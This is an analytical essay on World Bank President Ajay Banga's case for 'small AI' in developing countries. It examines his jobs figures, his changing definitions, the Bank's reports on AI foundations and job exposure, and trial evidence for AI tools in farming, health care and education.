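# Ajay Banga on "small AI" for farmers, health workers and teachers

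## Banga's case for small AI

Ajay Banga has been President of the World Bank Group since June 2023. He previously ran Mastercard, the payments company. The Bank answers to 189 member governments and finances development in poorer countries. Banga (2025) said in *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga at the 2025 Annual Meetings Plenary* that two of its arms fund public goods such as roads, electricity and schools, while others offer private investors capital, guarantees and insurance against political risk. He put the Bank's lending at $120 billion a year in an April 2026 conversation that the World Bank transcribed. His view of AI matters partly because it can influence how some of that money is spent.

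Since October 2025 Banga has argued that poorer countries stand to gain most from what he calls small AI. These are affordable tools built for a narrow local task, such as identifying a crop disease from a photograph. They work on everyday devices where power and internet connections are limited. The Bank calls the alternative big AI, meaning systems that rely on large language models and need very large amounts of data and computing power.

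A large language model, or LLM, is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and produce text on almost any subject. ChatGPT runs on one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Many LLMs are far less capable, and some are small enough to run on a phone. Banga often speaks as if every LLM had the same requirements as a frontier model.

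AI models also differ in what they produce. Generative AI produces text, speech or images, while predictive AI classifies or forecasts. For example, a predictive model might match a photograph of a leaf to one of the diseases it has learned to recognise, or estimate the chance of rain next week. Predictive models are often small and cheap to run, but not always, and generative models can also classify.

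### From four scarce ingredients to applications first

Banga gave the fullest version of the argument at the ATX Summit, a technology conference in Singapore, on 21 May 2026. He complained that LLMs "take the oxygen out of the room" whenever people discuss AI. According to the World Bank's transcript, *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, he listed four things an emerging market needs before LLMs can work well in it: large amounts of computing power, electricity and secure data, plus people who know how to use the systems. "Emerging markets" is Banga's usual phrase for what the Bank calls low- and middle-income countries. In his view, very few of these countries have all four. He added that electricity is a problem even in rich countries, and that total consumption will grow even if each unit of data takes less energy to process.

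An obvious objection is that most countries do not need the four ingredients, which are required to train and host a large model. A country that cannot build one could rent access to it instead. Its users would need only a phone and a connection, since the computing happens in a data centre that may be on another continent.

Banga anticipated the objection that a country short of computing power, such as Malawi, could buy AI services from abroad. He said people assume that data will always flow freely across borders, so that companies based in five countries can serve all the others. He expects that states will at some point treat data as a national security matter. A government might then, for instance, forbid clinics to send patients' records abroad, and its people would lose any service that depended on sending them. This argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because without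 it the objection would stand. But it rests on a forecast, and Banga offered no evidence for it in Singapore. Such restrictions would also affect any small AI tool that sends its data to a foreign server.

Banga argues that useful applications need far less. His two usual examples are a farmer in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh who photographs a diseased leaf with an old phone, and a nurse in rural Indonesia who sends a picture of a rash to a doctor shared among ten clinics. He described the doctor's app as running "at the edge", which means on a phone, tablet or other local machine (an edge device) that runs the model itself instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. He therefore concludes that anyone who wants to bring emerging markets along should start with applications.

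The moderator, Christine Tan, pointed out that small AI still needs electricity, which about 600 million people in Africa lack. Banga agreed and said that infrastructure comes first. He cited the World Bank's plan with the African Development Bank to bring power to 300 million Africans by 2030, of whom it had reached about 50 million. He also criticised governments that tax handsets and data plans for revenue, which raises the price of the devices the tools depend on. "Applications first" therefore ranks one kind of AI above another, while infrastructure still comes before both.

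### The jobs arithmetic

Banga's underlying aim is employment, and he repeats the same figures in speech after speech. He says that some 1.2 billion people in poorer countries will become old enough to work within 10 to 15 years. Economists project about 400 million new jobs for them. At ATX he said he took the projection "with a grain of salt", but that even if the economists were wrong by half and 600 million jobs appeared, a very large number of people would still go without. He expects the shortage to cause social unrest and illegal migration on a scale that richer countries will not accept. If the jobs do appear, he thinks Africa could do for world growth what Asia did over the past 30 or 40 years.

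The gap of 800 million is rougher than it sounds, because the 1.2 billion are people who turn 18, and not all of them will look for work immediately, or at all. The projection also doesn't account for AI. Banga called it "pre-AI" in the April conversation at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to the World Bank transcript.

Banga uses the word "job" broadly, to cover the work of entrepreneurs, owners of very small businesses and productive small farmers as well as employees. He calls this an inclusive way of talking about a chance for dignity. By this definition, a young woman who takes over her family's plot and makes a living from it has a job. He did not explain at ATX whether the economists' 400 million includes people like her. If it doesn't, the two numbers measure different things and the true gap is smaller.

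The case for small AI relies on the broad meaning of "jobs", under which a tool that helps a smallholder earn more counts as progress even if nobody gets hired. Banga sketched how this might happen at the October 2025 launch of AgriConnect, the Bank's programme for small farmers. In the World Bank's published text, the farmer's phone diagnoses disease, helps with the choice of fertiliser, warns of bad weather and moves payments. Those payments leave a record that can serve as a credit history. Lenders who can judge the risk better charge less, and cheaper credit draws in more lenders. The farmer in this sketch also gets a cooperative, better seed, irrigation and insurance, so it would be hard to tell how much of any rise in income came from the AI.

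At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Banga told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that small AI raises productivity with "no negative job consequences, only positive". He said big AI might slow white-collar hiring in the West but had not yet caused mass layoffs.

The claim is easy to believe for the Indonesian clinic, because the village has no skin specialist for an app to replace. It is less certain as a general rule. A farmer who gets more from each hour of labour may hire fewer labourers, and an app that gives advice may compete with people whose job is to give it. At ATX, Tan asked Banga how to persuade companies that habitually use AI to cut costs to use it to create jobs instead. Banga replied that nobody can persuade them to act against their investors' interests, and that the way forward is to show that AI used well brings a better return. That is realistic, but companies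 can also get a better return by cutting staff, and his answer does not rule that out.

### How the case developed

At AgriConnect, Banga mentioned small AI as one item in a list. He did not mention language models or contrast small AI with anything bigger. He said of the work in Uttar Pradesh that "it works, and it scales". In his plenary speech that month to the annual meetings of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he used the term once, again in connection with small farmers.

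By Davos, Banga was already contrasting small AI with LLMs. He told NDTV that LLMs need computing power, electricity, data and skilled people, and that very few countries outside the developed world had all four, "other than maybe India and China". He also warned that if the conversation stays fixed on large Western systems, "we will lose the hearts and minds of emerging markets".

In April, a week before the Bank's Spring Meetings, Banga spoke at length about the jobs agenda at the Atlantic Council but mentioned AI only in passing, remarking that it was a different matter in the developing world. The Bank said more in *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a brief dated 2 April, which defined small AI as practical, affordable solutions that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. The brief noted that 2.2 billion people remain offline and that low-income countries account for less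 than one percent of ChatGPT use. By May, a focus on small AI had become part of the Bank's digital and AI strategy, according to *Small AI to Big AI* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides by a senior economist at the Bank.

In the ATX conversation that month, Banga added the warning about data and made a proposal. He said he wanted to create a centre in Singapore that would use the country's talent to build small AI for emerging markets, and that he would raise the idea with the Prime Minister later that day. The World Bank Group had already launched a water centre in Singapore (World Bank, 2024). The Bank also has a Global AI and Digital Center, which according to Choi passes on lessons from South Korea's policies to the Bank's client countries. As of early December 2026, neither the Bank nor Singapore seems to have announced a small AI centre.

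IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026), published on 5 October, reported a discussion at Columbia University in which Banga added capital to the list as a fifth ingredient. He also described small AI as "predictive tools", a type of model, where he had previously defined it by its purpose and the devices it runs on. The new label suits the photograph of the leaf but suits the rest of his example less well, because the tool he described at Columbia does more than sort pictures. The farmer also speaks into her phone, and the tool replies with the disease, the insecticide and the price at her local cooperative.

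Banga said LLMs could affect a third of jobs in rich countries, a single-digit percentage in middle-income countries and none in low-income ones.

A week later, on 12 October, Banga sounded more careful on a panel about small AI and jobs at the annual meetings in Bangkok. According to ThaiPublica's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026), a report in Thai, he called job losses from LLMs possible but not yet provable. He also said the term small AI came from a meeting of the Jobs Council, an advisory group that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, co-chairs. China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026) reports him saying that slow adoption may be the greater danger for developing economies. He also asked governments to collect better data on how AI affects work, above all in low-income countries, where the effects are only beginning to show. That request is hard to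 reconcile with a flat zero. His definition of small AI had also changed again. It was now AI for a specific purpose, on devices like smartphones, that processes data locally and supports local languages, and he did not mention prediction. According to RYT9's *IMF&World Bank* (2026), another Thai report, he hoped to see small AI in real use across emerging markets within five years.

Banga had usually contrasted small AI with LLMs, but this was also changing. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026), the page announcing the panel, contrasted it with frontier models instead. Four days after the panel, Banga did the same in *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga at the 2026 Annual Meetings Plenary* (2026), saying that the demands of big AI put frontier models beyond the "immediate reach" of many developing countries. This claim is narrower than the one he made in Singapore and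 easier to defend, because it leaves room for smaller language models and allows that frontier models may come within reach later.

The list in that speech was back to four items and left out capital. On 27 October Banga told CNBC that the availability of capital was "not really an issue", according to EconoTimes' *World Bank's Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026). This may be consistent with his remarks at Columbia, where he was talking about the money it takes to run LLMs. On CNBC he was talking about investors' appetite for emerging-market projects, which he contrasted with their hesitation over large AI projects in rich countries. It is unclear whether he now counts capital among the obstacles.

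### What Banga does not address

In the ATX and Atlantic Council conversations and the two speeches of October 2025, Banga focuses on access and jobs. He does not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. The omission barely weakens his case for the tools, because a program that recognises leaf blight poses neither danger. But an accident with a frontier model built elsewhere could still harm a country that builds none.

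He also does not discuss the more everyday risk that the tools will sometimes be wrong. A farmer who gets the wrong diagnosis buys the wrong insecticide and may lose the crop. A patient whose rash is mistaken for eczema goes home with the wrong ointment. Banga does not say how often such errors happen or who is responsible for them, and the four texts include no crop yields, recovery rates or test scores for any of the tools he recommends.

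## What the World Bank's reports say about AI foundations and jobs

The World Bank's researchers have been franker than its president about the limits of small AI. Their main account of it is in *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025: Strengthening AI Foundations*, published in November 2025, a month after Banga's AgriConnect speech. Most of the report concerns power, networks, data and skills, and small AI takes up about three of the overview's 26 pages.

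Those pages list five traits from a September 2025 blog post by two Bank officials, Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang. A small AI tool has a narrow scope and serves a local need. It is trained on smaller, specialised datasets. It can run on edge devices, work offline and use existing infrastructure. Its makers customise a pre-trained open-source or proprietary model. It is also cheap, because it needs less data, computing power and cloud use. Banga tends to leave out customisation, although it means that many of these tools can exist only because somebody else first paid to train a model.

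The researchers also concede that small AI is "less accurate and scalable" than big AI. Banga had said that the work in Uttar Pradesh scales. Both statements can be true, since a tool can spread across one Indian state and still not spread as easily as a chatbot that anyone with a browser can open. But the researchers give no numbers with this concession, so a health ministry can't tell from it how many more patients a small tool would misdiagnose. A village with no signal can't use the more accurate model, so the fair comparison there is between small AI and no advice at all.

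The researchers differ more from Banga over the purpose of small AI. Banga presents it as the AI that suits poorer countries, while the researchers see it as a first step that gets people used to AI, gives local developers experience and prepares the country for more advanced systems. They call it a "short-sighted miscalculation" to neglect AI's long-term potential for the sake of immediate needs. They want the more digitally advanced developing countries to produce AI in some niches as well as buy it. Banga moved some way towards this view in October 2026, when he said only that frontier models were out of immediate reach.

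The idea of a natural progression is plausible, but the researchers offer little evidence for it. A farmer who learns to photograph leaves has learnt something about AI, but that doesn't bring her country any closer to a reliable grid or a data centre, which somebody has to pay for separately.

### The 4Cs

The report lists four foundations a country needs, the 4Cs: connectivity, compute, context and competency. They overlap with the four ingredients that Banga says LLMs require. Banga uses his list to explain why poorer countries should start with something other than LLMs, whereas according to the report, small AI needs the same foundations, but less of each.

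Connectivity includes the network, electricity and a device. For Banga's farmer, it means a charged phone, a signal and enough money for data. Even an app that works offline often has to connect occasionally for updates. Mobile networks reach more than 98 percent of the world's population, so cost is now a bigger problem than coverage. A basic fixed broadband plan took 29 percent of monthly income in low-income countries in 2024, and only 27 percent of people there used the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries. An estimated 2.6 billion people were offline that year. The Bank's 2026 publications put the number at 2.2 billion.

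Compute is processing power, which comes from chips, servers and data centres. If the model runs on the farmer's phone, it uses the phone's processing power. Otherwise it runs in a data centre, often abroad, and the farmer waits for the answer to come back. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

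The World Bank advises the least prepared countries to rely mostly on foreign data centres and cloud services, the dependence that worried Banga in Singapore. The Bank's researchers mention the same danger but seem to accept it so that these countries can get started, because domestic data centres need cheap power and enough local customers, and many poorer countries have neither.

Context means data and content that fit the place. Without it, a nurse in rural Indonesia might get an answer in the wrong language, or advice that requires a laboratory nearby. About 19 percent of the world's people speak English, but in April 2024 English accounted for 56 percent of the open data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Rich countries were also home to 85 percent of the start-ups that supply training data. English is less dominant in video. In 2022 about 21 percent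 of YouTube videos were in English and almost 8 percent were in Hindi. This wider mix of languages may help developers build voice tools, which suit people who can't read.

Competency means the skills a user needs to open the tool, take a usable photograph and notice when the answer looks wrong. In 2023, 66 percent of people in high-income countries had basic digital skills, compared with less than 5 percent in low-income countries, although the low-income figure is based on data from only five countries. Many people also lack more basic skills, such as reading. In 2024, 89 percent of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text. People who cannot read well can ask a question by voice call, but they may still struggle to check the answer.

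### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank's flagship *World Development Report 2026* followed in August 2026. It sorts a country's options into three stages. A country adopts AI when its people use off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots. It adapts AI when local developers fit existing models to local languages, laws or crops. It advances AI when it builds frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Few countries can afford to advance. The Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, a sum larger than the annual output of many developing countries.

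In 2025 the Bank told the least prepared countries simply to adopt AI. The 2026 team says that every country must also adapt it, because tools trained in one place often fail in another. One medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. In his foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, calls adaptation "the mainstay" of the strategy.

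Adapting a model costs far less than building one, but it still takes local data, some computing power and skilled developers, so the poorest countries will find it hardest. They are also the least prepared. By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had.

Small AI belongs to both early stages. Gill expects it to be most countries' first step in adoption, and the main text describes it as a way of adapting. The team has also broadened the term to include a large model in the cloud, provided people can reach it by voice call or text from a basic phone.

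The 2026 report gives some evidence that countries can move from one stage to the next. Malaysia spent decades assembling computer chips before a local company, SkyeChip, launched the first advanced chip designed in the country in 2025. In India, Sarvam AI has begun to train new models instead of only modifying existing ones. But both countries already had large technology industries, so their experience may be a poor guide for Malawi.

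Gill writes that developing countries have more to gain from AI than richer ones, and less to fear. The growth estimates in the same report don't support the claim that they have more to gain. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises the annual growth that advanced economies can sustain during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent, and the rate for developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent. The report also projects productivity gains in advanced economies more than double those in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of that gap to wider use of AI in rich countries. Gill may mean that expert advice is worth more where experts are scarce, which is a reasonable claim but not one about growth.

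In the foreword, Gill also argues that richer countries can "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity", but developing countries should ask whether they will be late for another technological revolution. As a warning, Gill cites the first Industrial Revolution. Income per person in Britain was about four times India's when it began and ten times India's by the end of the 20th century. These are Gill's views, and Banga did not discuss catastrophic risk in his main speeches on small AI.

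Gill has a point about priorities, because a ministry with few staff can do more to improve its clinics than to influence an AI laboratory in California. But countries that leave the subject to others give up their say over a risk that could still affect them. The main report is less dismissive than the foreword and urges developing countries to take part in international talks on AI rules.

### Which jobs are at risk

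At Columbia University in October 2026, Banga gave rough figures for the shares of jobs that LLMs could affect. The main text of the 2026 report gives different figures, which the World Bank (2026) repeated in its press release. Gill's foreword gives a third set.

| Estimate | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Banga: jobs that LLMs could affect | A third | Single-digit percentage in middle-income, none in low-income |
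| World Bank, main text: jobs that generative AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| World Bank, press release: jobs that AI could enhance | 18.7% | 16.2% |
| Gill's foreword: jobs susceptible to automation | More than a third | Less than a tenth |

The main text's figures come from researchers' ratings of each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work generative AI could do. The researchers take high exposure as a sign that AI will probably automate the job, and medium exposure as a sign that it will help the worker. They then look at how many people hold each kind of job in 137 countries. Poorer countries have lower shares of exposed jobs because many of their people farm or do other manual work. The method measures what AI could do and does not count layoffs.

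Banga's figure of a third is close to 32.9 percent, the sum of the two high-income shares, so he may have been counting every job that AI changes, for better or worse. But the same sum for low- and middle-income countries is 20.7 percent, and his single-digit figure fits only the share of jobs at risk. If he used these shares, he compared all the affected jobs in rich countries with only the threatened ones in poorer countries, which exaggerates the contrast.

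His figure of zero for the poorest countries is harder to check, because the 4.5 percent covers low- and middle-income countries together. It may be close to right for now, since only 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 24 percent in high-income countries. But it seems too low as a forecast, because even the poorest countries have clerks and accountants.

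The foreword's "more than a third" is over twice the 14.2 percent in the main text, though both describe automation. The most likely explanation is that they use different cut-off scores for counting a job as exposed. According to a note in the report, other studies get higher shares by setting the cut-off at the median occupation. A lower cut-off would raise the shares for both groups of countries, which fits the foreword. Gill may also have added the enhanced jobs to the threatened ones for rich countries, as Banga perhaps did. Gill doesn't explain how the foreword's figure was calculated, so the main text's figures are safer to use.

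The 16.2 percent estimate can't show that small AI in particular will improve these jobs, because it covers generative AI of all sizes. It includes ChatGPT as well as small AI tools that are generative, but leaves out any benefit from predictive tools, such as one that recognises leaf blight.

Gill warns that AI threatens call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. These are a small share of all jobs, but they have offered a way into the middle class in many developing countries. The World Bank's full 2025 report calls the broader danger "premature de-professionalization", meaning that skilled service jobs stop growing as a share of employment earlier, and at a lower national income, than they otherwise would.

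There are early signs of this. After generative AI arrived, Indian employers advertised fewer white-collar jobs in the occupations most open to automation, and entry-level workers were affected most. Researchers found a similar pattern in China. On one large freelance platform, the number of jobs that clients sent to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025, although other studies find no measurable effect on outsourcing or suggest that AI could increase it. Fewer vacancies don't necessarily mean dismissals, so Banga could still tell the Bangkok panel that job losses were not yet provable. But the World Bank had published these findings two months earlier, and they are less reassuring than his phrase suggests.

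They also make Banga's claim that small AI has no negative consequences for jobs less reassuring. A country that uses only small AI can still lose jobs to big AI. A call centre in Manila, for example, loses work when a client abroad buys a chatbot. Some of the lost jobs are ones that the 1.2 billion young people Banga cites might have hoped for.

### Electricity and leapfrogging

Electricity is the hardest constraint because the other foundations depend on it. Phones and the masts that connect them both need power. The 2025 report puts universal access to electricity first in its advice to the least prepared countries. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity supply.

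Through Mission 300, the electricity plan that Banga cited in Singapore, the World Bank and its partners aim to bring power to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. In May 2026, Banga said they had reached about 50 million. Even if the deadline is the end of 2030, they would have to reach about 55 million more people each year, which exceeds their total as of May 2026. About 600 million Africans lack power, so meeting the target would still leave roughly half of them without it, before accounting for population growth.

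Small AI depends less on a reliable electricity supply because it can run on a phone, which a cheap solar panel can charge. A clinic needs a reliable supply to keep a computer and a router running all day. Farmers still need a way to charge their phones, however little power the model needs.

Many people hope that poorer countries will leapfrog, or skip a stage of development, as many Africans did when they adopted mobile money without ever having a bank account. The 2025 report calls the opportunity "tangible". Banga sounds less sure. When asked about it one October, apparently in 2025, he replied, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me." Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, quotes him in *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*, an opinion piece for GovInsider, but doesn't say where Banga was speaking. According to the headline, Banga doesn't believe in leapfrogging,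 which goes further than the words in the article.

Shareef argues that mobile money spread easily because there was no older banking system to replace, whereas AI needs large amounts of computing power and electricity. He thinks governments can still leapfrog in how they govern technology, for example by building digital identity and payment systems without decades of old software to work around.

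The comparison with mobile money supports Banga's caution. People could bank by phone without a local branch only because companies had already built the phone network. A village might likewise use small AI without waiting for a resident doctor or agronomist, but it would need electricity first.

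## Whether the tools help farmers, health workers and teachers

Governments and developers often report how many people use an AI tool, because users are easy to count. It is harder to find out whether those people earn more, recover sooner or learn faster than they would have without it. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the tool and compare the two groups. Banga cites no such trial when he describes his two usual examples, so most of the useful evidence comes from other tools.

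### Farming

Banga told the Uttar Pradesh story most fully at Columbia University in October 2026. In his account, reported by IANS, a woman who cannot read speaks into a 3G phone and points its camera at the back of a diseased leaf. The tool identifies the disease and offers her an insecticide from her local cooperative for 25 rupees, roughly 30 US cents. She presses a button to buy it. He had said earlier, in Singapore, that the cooperative delivers it. Delivery matters as much as the phone, because a diagnosis is little use to a farmer who can't get the treatment.

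The tool is a small part of UP-AGREES, a project meant to raise the incomes of one million producers in the east of the state and in the Bundelkhand region. The World Bank (2024) approved a $325.1 million loan for the project in December 2024. The project also pays for better access to credit and markets. It is now part of AgriConnect, through which the Bank hopes to help 300 million small farmers worldwide produce a surplus to sell. Google and other partners are helping with the project's digital platform, UP-AGRIVERSE, which combines farming advice, market information and financial services.

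The results in the World Bank's own story about the project come from a new way of planting rice. Farmer Surja Devi harvested nine tonnes per hectare, more than double her usual yield, after sowing seed directly in the field instead of transplanting seedlings. Another farmer said the method had cut his costs by more than $120 per hectare. The story mentions no evaluation of the leaf tool and doesn't report how often its diagnoses are right. It is therefore little evidence that the AI "works, and it scales", as Banga said of the work in Uttar Pradesh.

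Better evidence comes from Telangana, a state in southern India. The World Bank's 2026 report says an AI forecasting system there brought some farmers net savings of up to $560 each, according to IANS (2026). The claim seems to rest on a trial the Bank helped to fund. For *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered farmers in the first group a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would arrive, and those in the second group insurance against a late monsoon. The third group got neither.

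The 2022 forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. Whether this was good news depended on what a farmer had expected. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had counted on one. The table compares farmers who got the forecast with farmers who had expected the same monsoon but got neither the forecast nor insurance. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). The welfare index combines measures such as food, assets and savings, and is expressed in standard deviations, which reflect how much households normally differ from one another.

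| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Farm profit, all farms | Farm profit, farms without flooding | Welfare index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 22% less | $400 lower | $341 lower | 0.14 higher |
| Average monsoon | No clear change | No clear change | $96 lower | No change |
| Late monsoon | 21% more | $65 lower | $498 higher | 0.05 higher |

The profit estimates are rough, partly because heavy floods in July destroyed crops that some farmers had planted in response to the good news. The clearest sign that the forecast helped is a 7 percent rise in food consumption per person across all farmers who received it.

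The $560 probably applies only to farmers who had expected an early monsoon. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Burlig and colleagues reported that these farmers' net savings (savings minus debts) rose substantially, mainly because their debts fell by half. The farmers had planted less, so they may have needed to borrow less, but their farm profits fell too. It would be a mistake to read the $560 as extra income or as what a typical farmer gained.

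The forecast was not clearly AI either, since Burlig and colleagues describe a statistical method that looks for the tipping point at which the monsoon begins in a particular place. Their trial shows that an accurate forecast is worth having, whatever method produces it. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) lists five randomised trials, including the one in Telangana, and the other four also found gains, though smaller ones, of between $5 and $141 per farmer.

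AI may help by making good forecasts cheaper and more common. According to the Innovation Commission, India sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025 at a cost of less than half a US cent each. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance, which no other forecast available to the farmers had done. The 38 million figure counts farmers who received a message and doesn't measure how many acted on it.

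In the Indian state of Odisha, a government phone service that began as Ama Krushi gives farming advice to more than seven million farmers. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, a randomised evaluation in 2025 found that the service improved harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. But the service started in 2018 and added AI later, and the Bank does not say how much of the advice in the trial, if any, came from AI.

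The results for farm chatbots look more dramatic but are less reliable. Users of Virtual Agronomist, which operates in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. The Bank's researchers point out that farmers who sign up may be better managers, or have more fertiliser, than those who don't. They are less careful about Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian chatbot that handled about 2.7 million queries in 186 days. They call that volume "even more telling", although they acknowledge that the chatbot answers questions about a government payment and gives no farming advice.

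### Health

In Banga's Indonesian example, a rural clinic has a nurse and a midwife but no doctor of its own. When the nurse photographs a rash she doesn't recognise, the doctor who serves ten such clinics puts the picture through an AI app. The answer may be that the patient has eczema and can go home with an ointment, or that the patient should go to a regional hospital in 14 days.

According to the World Bank's transcript, Banga said "we have done" this with the Indonesian government, which suggests the app exists. He did not name it or say how many clinics use it, so he could be describing anything from a pilot to a national service, and Indonesian nurses may not use it routinely.

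Reading medical images is nevertheless one of the things AI does best in health care. A well-studied example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. A health worker photographs the patient's retina, and software checks the photo for signs of damage. If the software finds any, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.

Early attempts showed that much can go wrong outside a laboratory. In 2020 researchers at Google reported that their eye-screening tool had rejected more than 20 percent of the images that nurses took in Thai clinics. Rejecting a poor image was safer than guessing, but it left those patients without a result, even though the tool was accurate on good photographs.

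Later results were better. Clinics in Bangladesh with access to AI screening saw 39.5 percent more patients a day, according to the World Bank. That figure measures how quickly the clinics worked. The effect on patients' sight depends on how many cases the software caught and how many of those patients then got treatment. In a study in Rwanda, patients were 30.1 percent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their images than when they had to wait for a person to do it.

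The World Bank also promotes, as small AI, programs that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Whether they are worth the money depends on what a health service would do without them. In Maharashtra, India, an official assessment found one such program more accurate and cheaper than human readers. In mobile screening camps in Nigeria, adding AI-read X-rays to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

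Researchers have tested a more ambitious tool at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer types notes, the tool, called AI Consult, checks them and warns of possible mistakes. A red alert means something looks wrong or harmful. The officer can ignore the advice.

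*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. All the users surveyed said the tool had improved their care. But fewer errors matter only if patients end up healthier, which a later trial tested.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been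 due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

A panel of experts was more likely to judge an officer's recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. Because the panel graded written records, some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better decisions.

Several things could explain why better records did not lead to clearly better health. So few treatments failed in either group that even a useful tool had little room to show an effect, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. The officers also ignored a lot of good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice in 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers fully followed only 195. The panel rated 42 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so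 the officers had to judge which ones to follow, but it thought they had usually judged wrongly.

A trial of this size can also miss rare benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Catching one such case can matter more than improving a hundred notes, but nobody can tell from an anecdote how often it happens. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that measuring modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

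The case for the tool is stronger on cost. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the computers, the records system and the staff who maintain it, all of which a public clinic without electronic records would have to pay for first.

In a study in Nigeria, a language model did not reliably detect missed diagnoses, and health workers who found its feedback helpful were poor at telling good advice from bad. The World Bank's researchers conclude that language models in frontline health care are "not yet a priority", a much less enthusiastic view than the one in the Bank's publicity for AI.

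A March 2026 review of more than 280,000 papers found nearly 10,000 on AI in health care. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and health workers in a place with few resources. Of those, 17 measured the tool's effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

### Education

Banga often names education as a use for small AI, but in his main speeches he describes no classroom tool in the way he describes the leaf or the rash. The World Bank is more specific in its April 2026 brief on small AI, where it says that lightweight AI tutors are helping pupils achieve gains "comparable to an additional year of schooling".

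That could describe Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana use on WhatsApp. It costs about $5 per pupil a year. In 2024, Henkel and colleagues published a trial of Rori with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Some pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their normal maths lessons, while the others had only the lessons. The Rori group's scores improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than the others' did, which is a large effect for such a cheap programme. But this group also spent an extra hour a week on maths, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the extra practice.

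Teachers had a bigger role in a Nigerian trial by De Simone and colleagues, which the World Bank published in 2025. For six weeks, secondary pupils stayed after school to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, while teachers supervised and gave them opening prompts. Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on the researchers' test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.21 higher on their regular end-of-term exam. The exam is the better guide to what they learned at school, because the researchers' test included subjects that the programme had practically taught and in which the comparison group was weak. As in Ghana, the comparison group got no extra teaching time.

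Researchers convert such results into years of schooling by dividing the gain by the amount pupils normally learn in a year. The World Bank's 2026 report assumes that one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, so a year is worth about 0.21 standard deviations. By this measure, the Nigerian exam result equals one extra year and the Ghanaian result about 1.7 years, more than the one year people usually quote for Rori.

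Converting the gain into years of schooling makes it sound larger than it is, because many pupils in these countries learn very little in a year. A child who gains "an extra year" has not covered the next year's syllabus and would probably still be far behind a child of the same age in a good school.

The Bank's own researchers also found a smaller gain than the one in its brief. They combined 17 estimates from six studies in five countries and calculated an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from 30 sessions, or a little over half a year. They warn that even this may be too high, because the studies are few and small. The only African trials, in Ghana and Nigeria, produced some of the largest gains.

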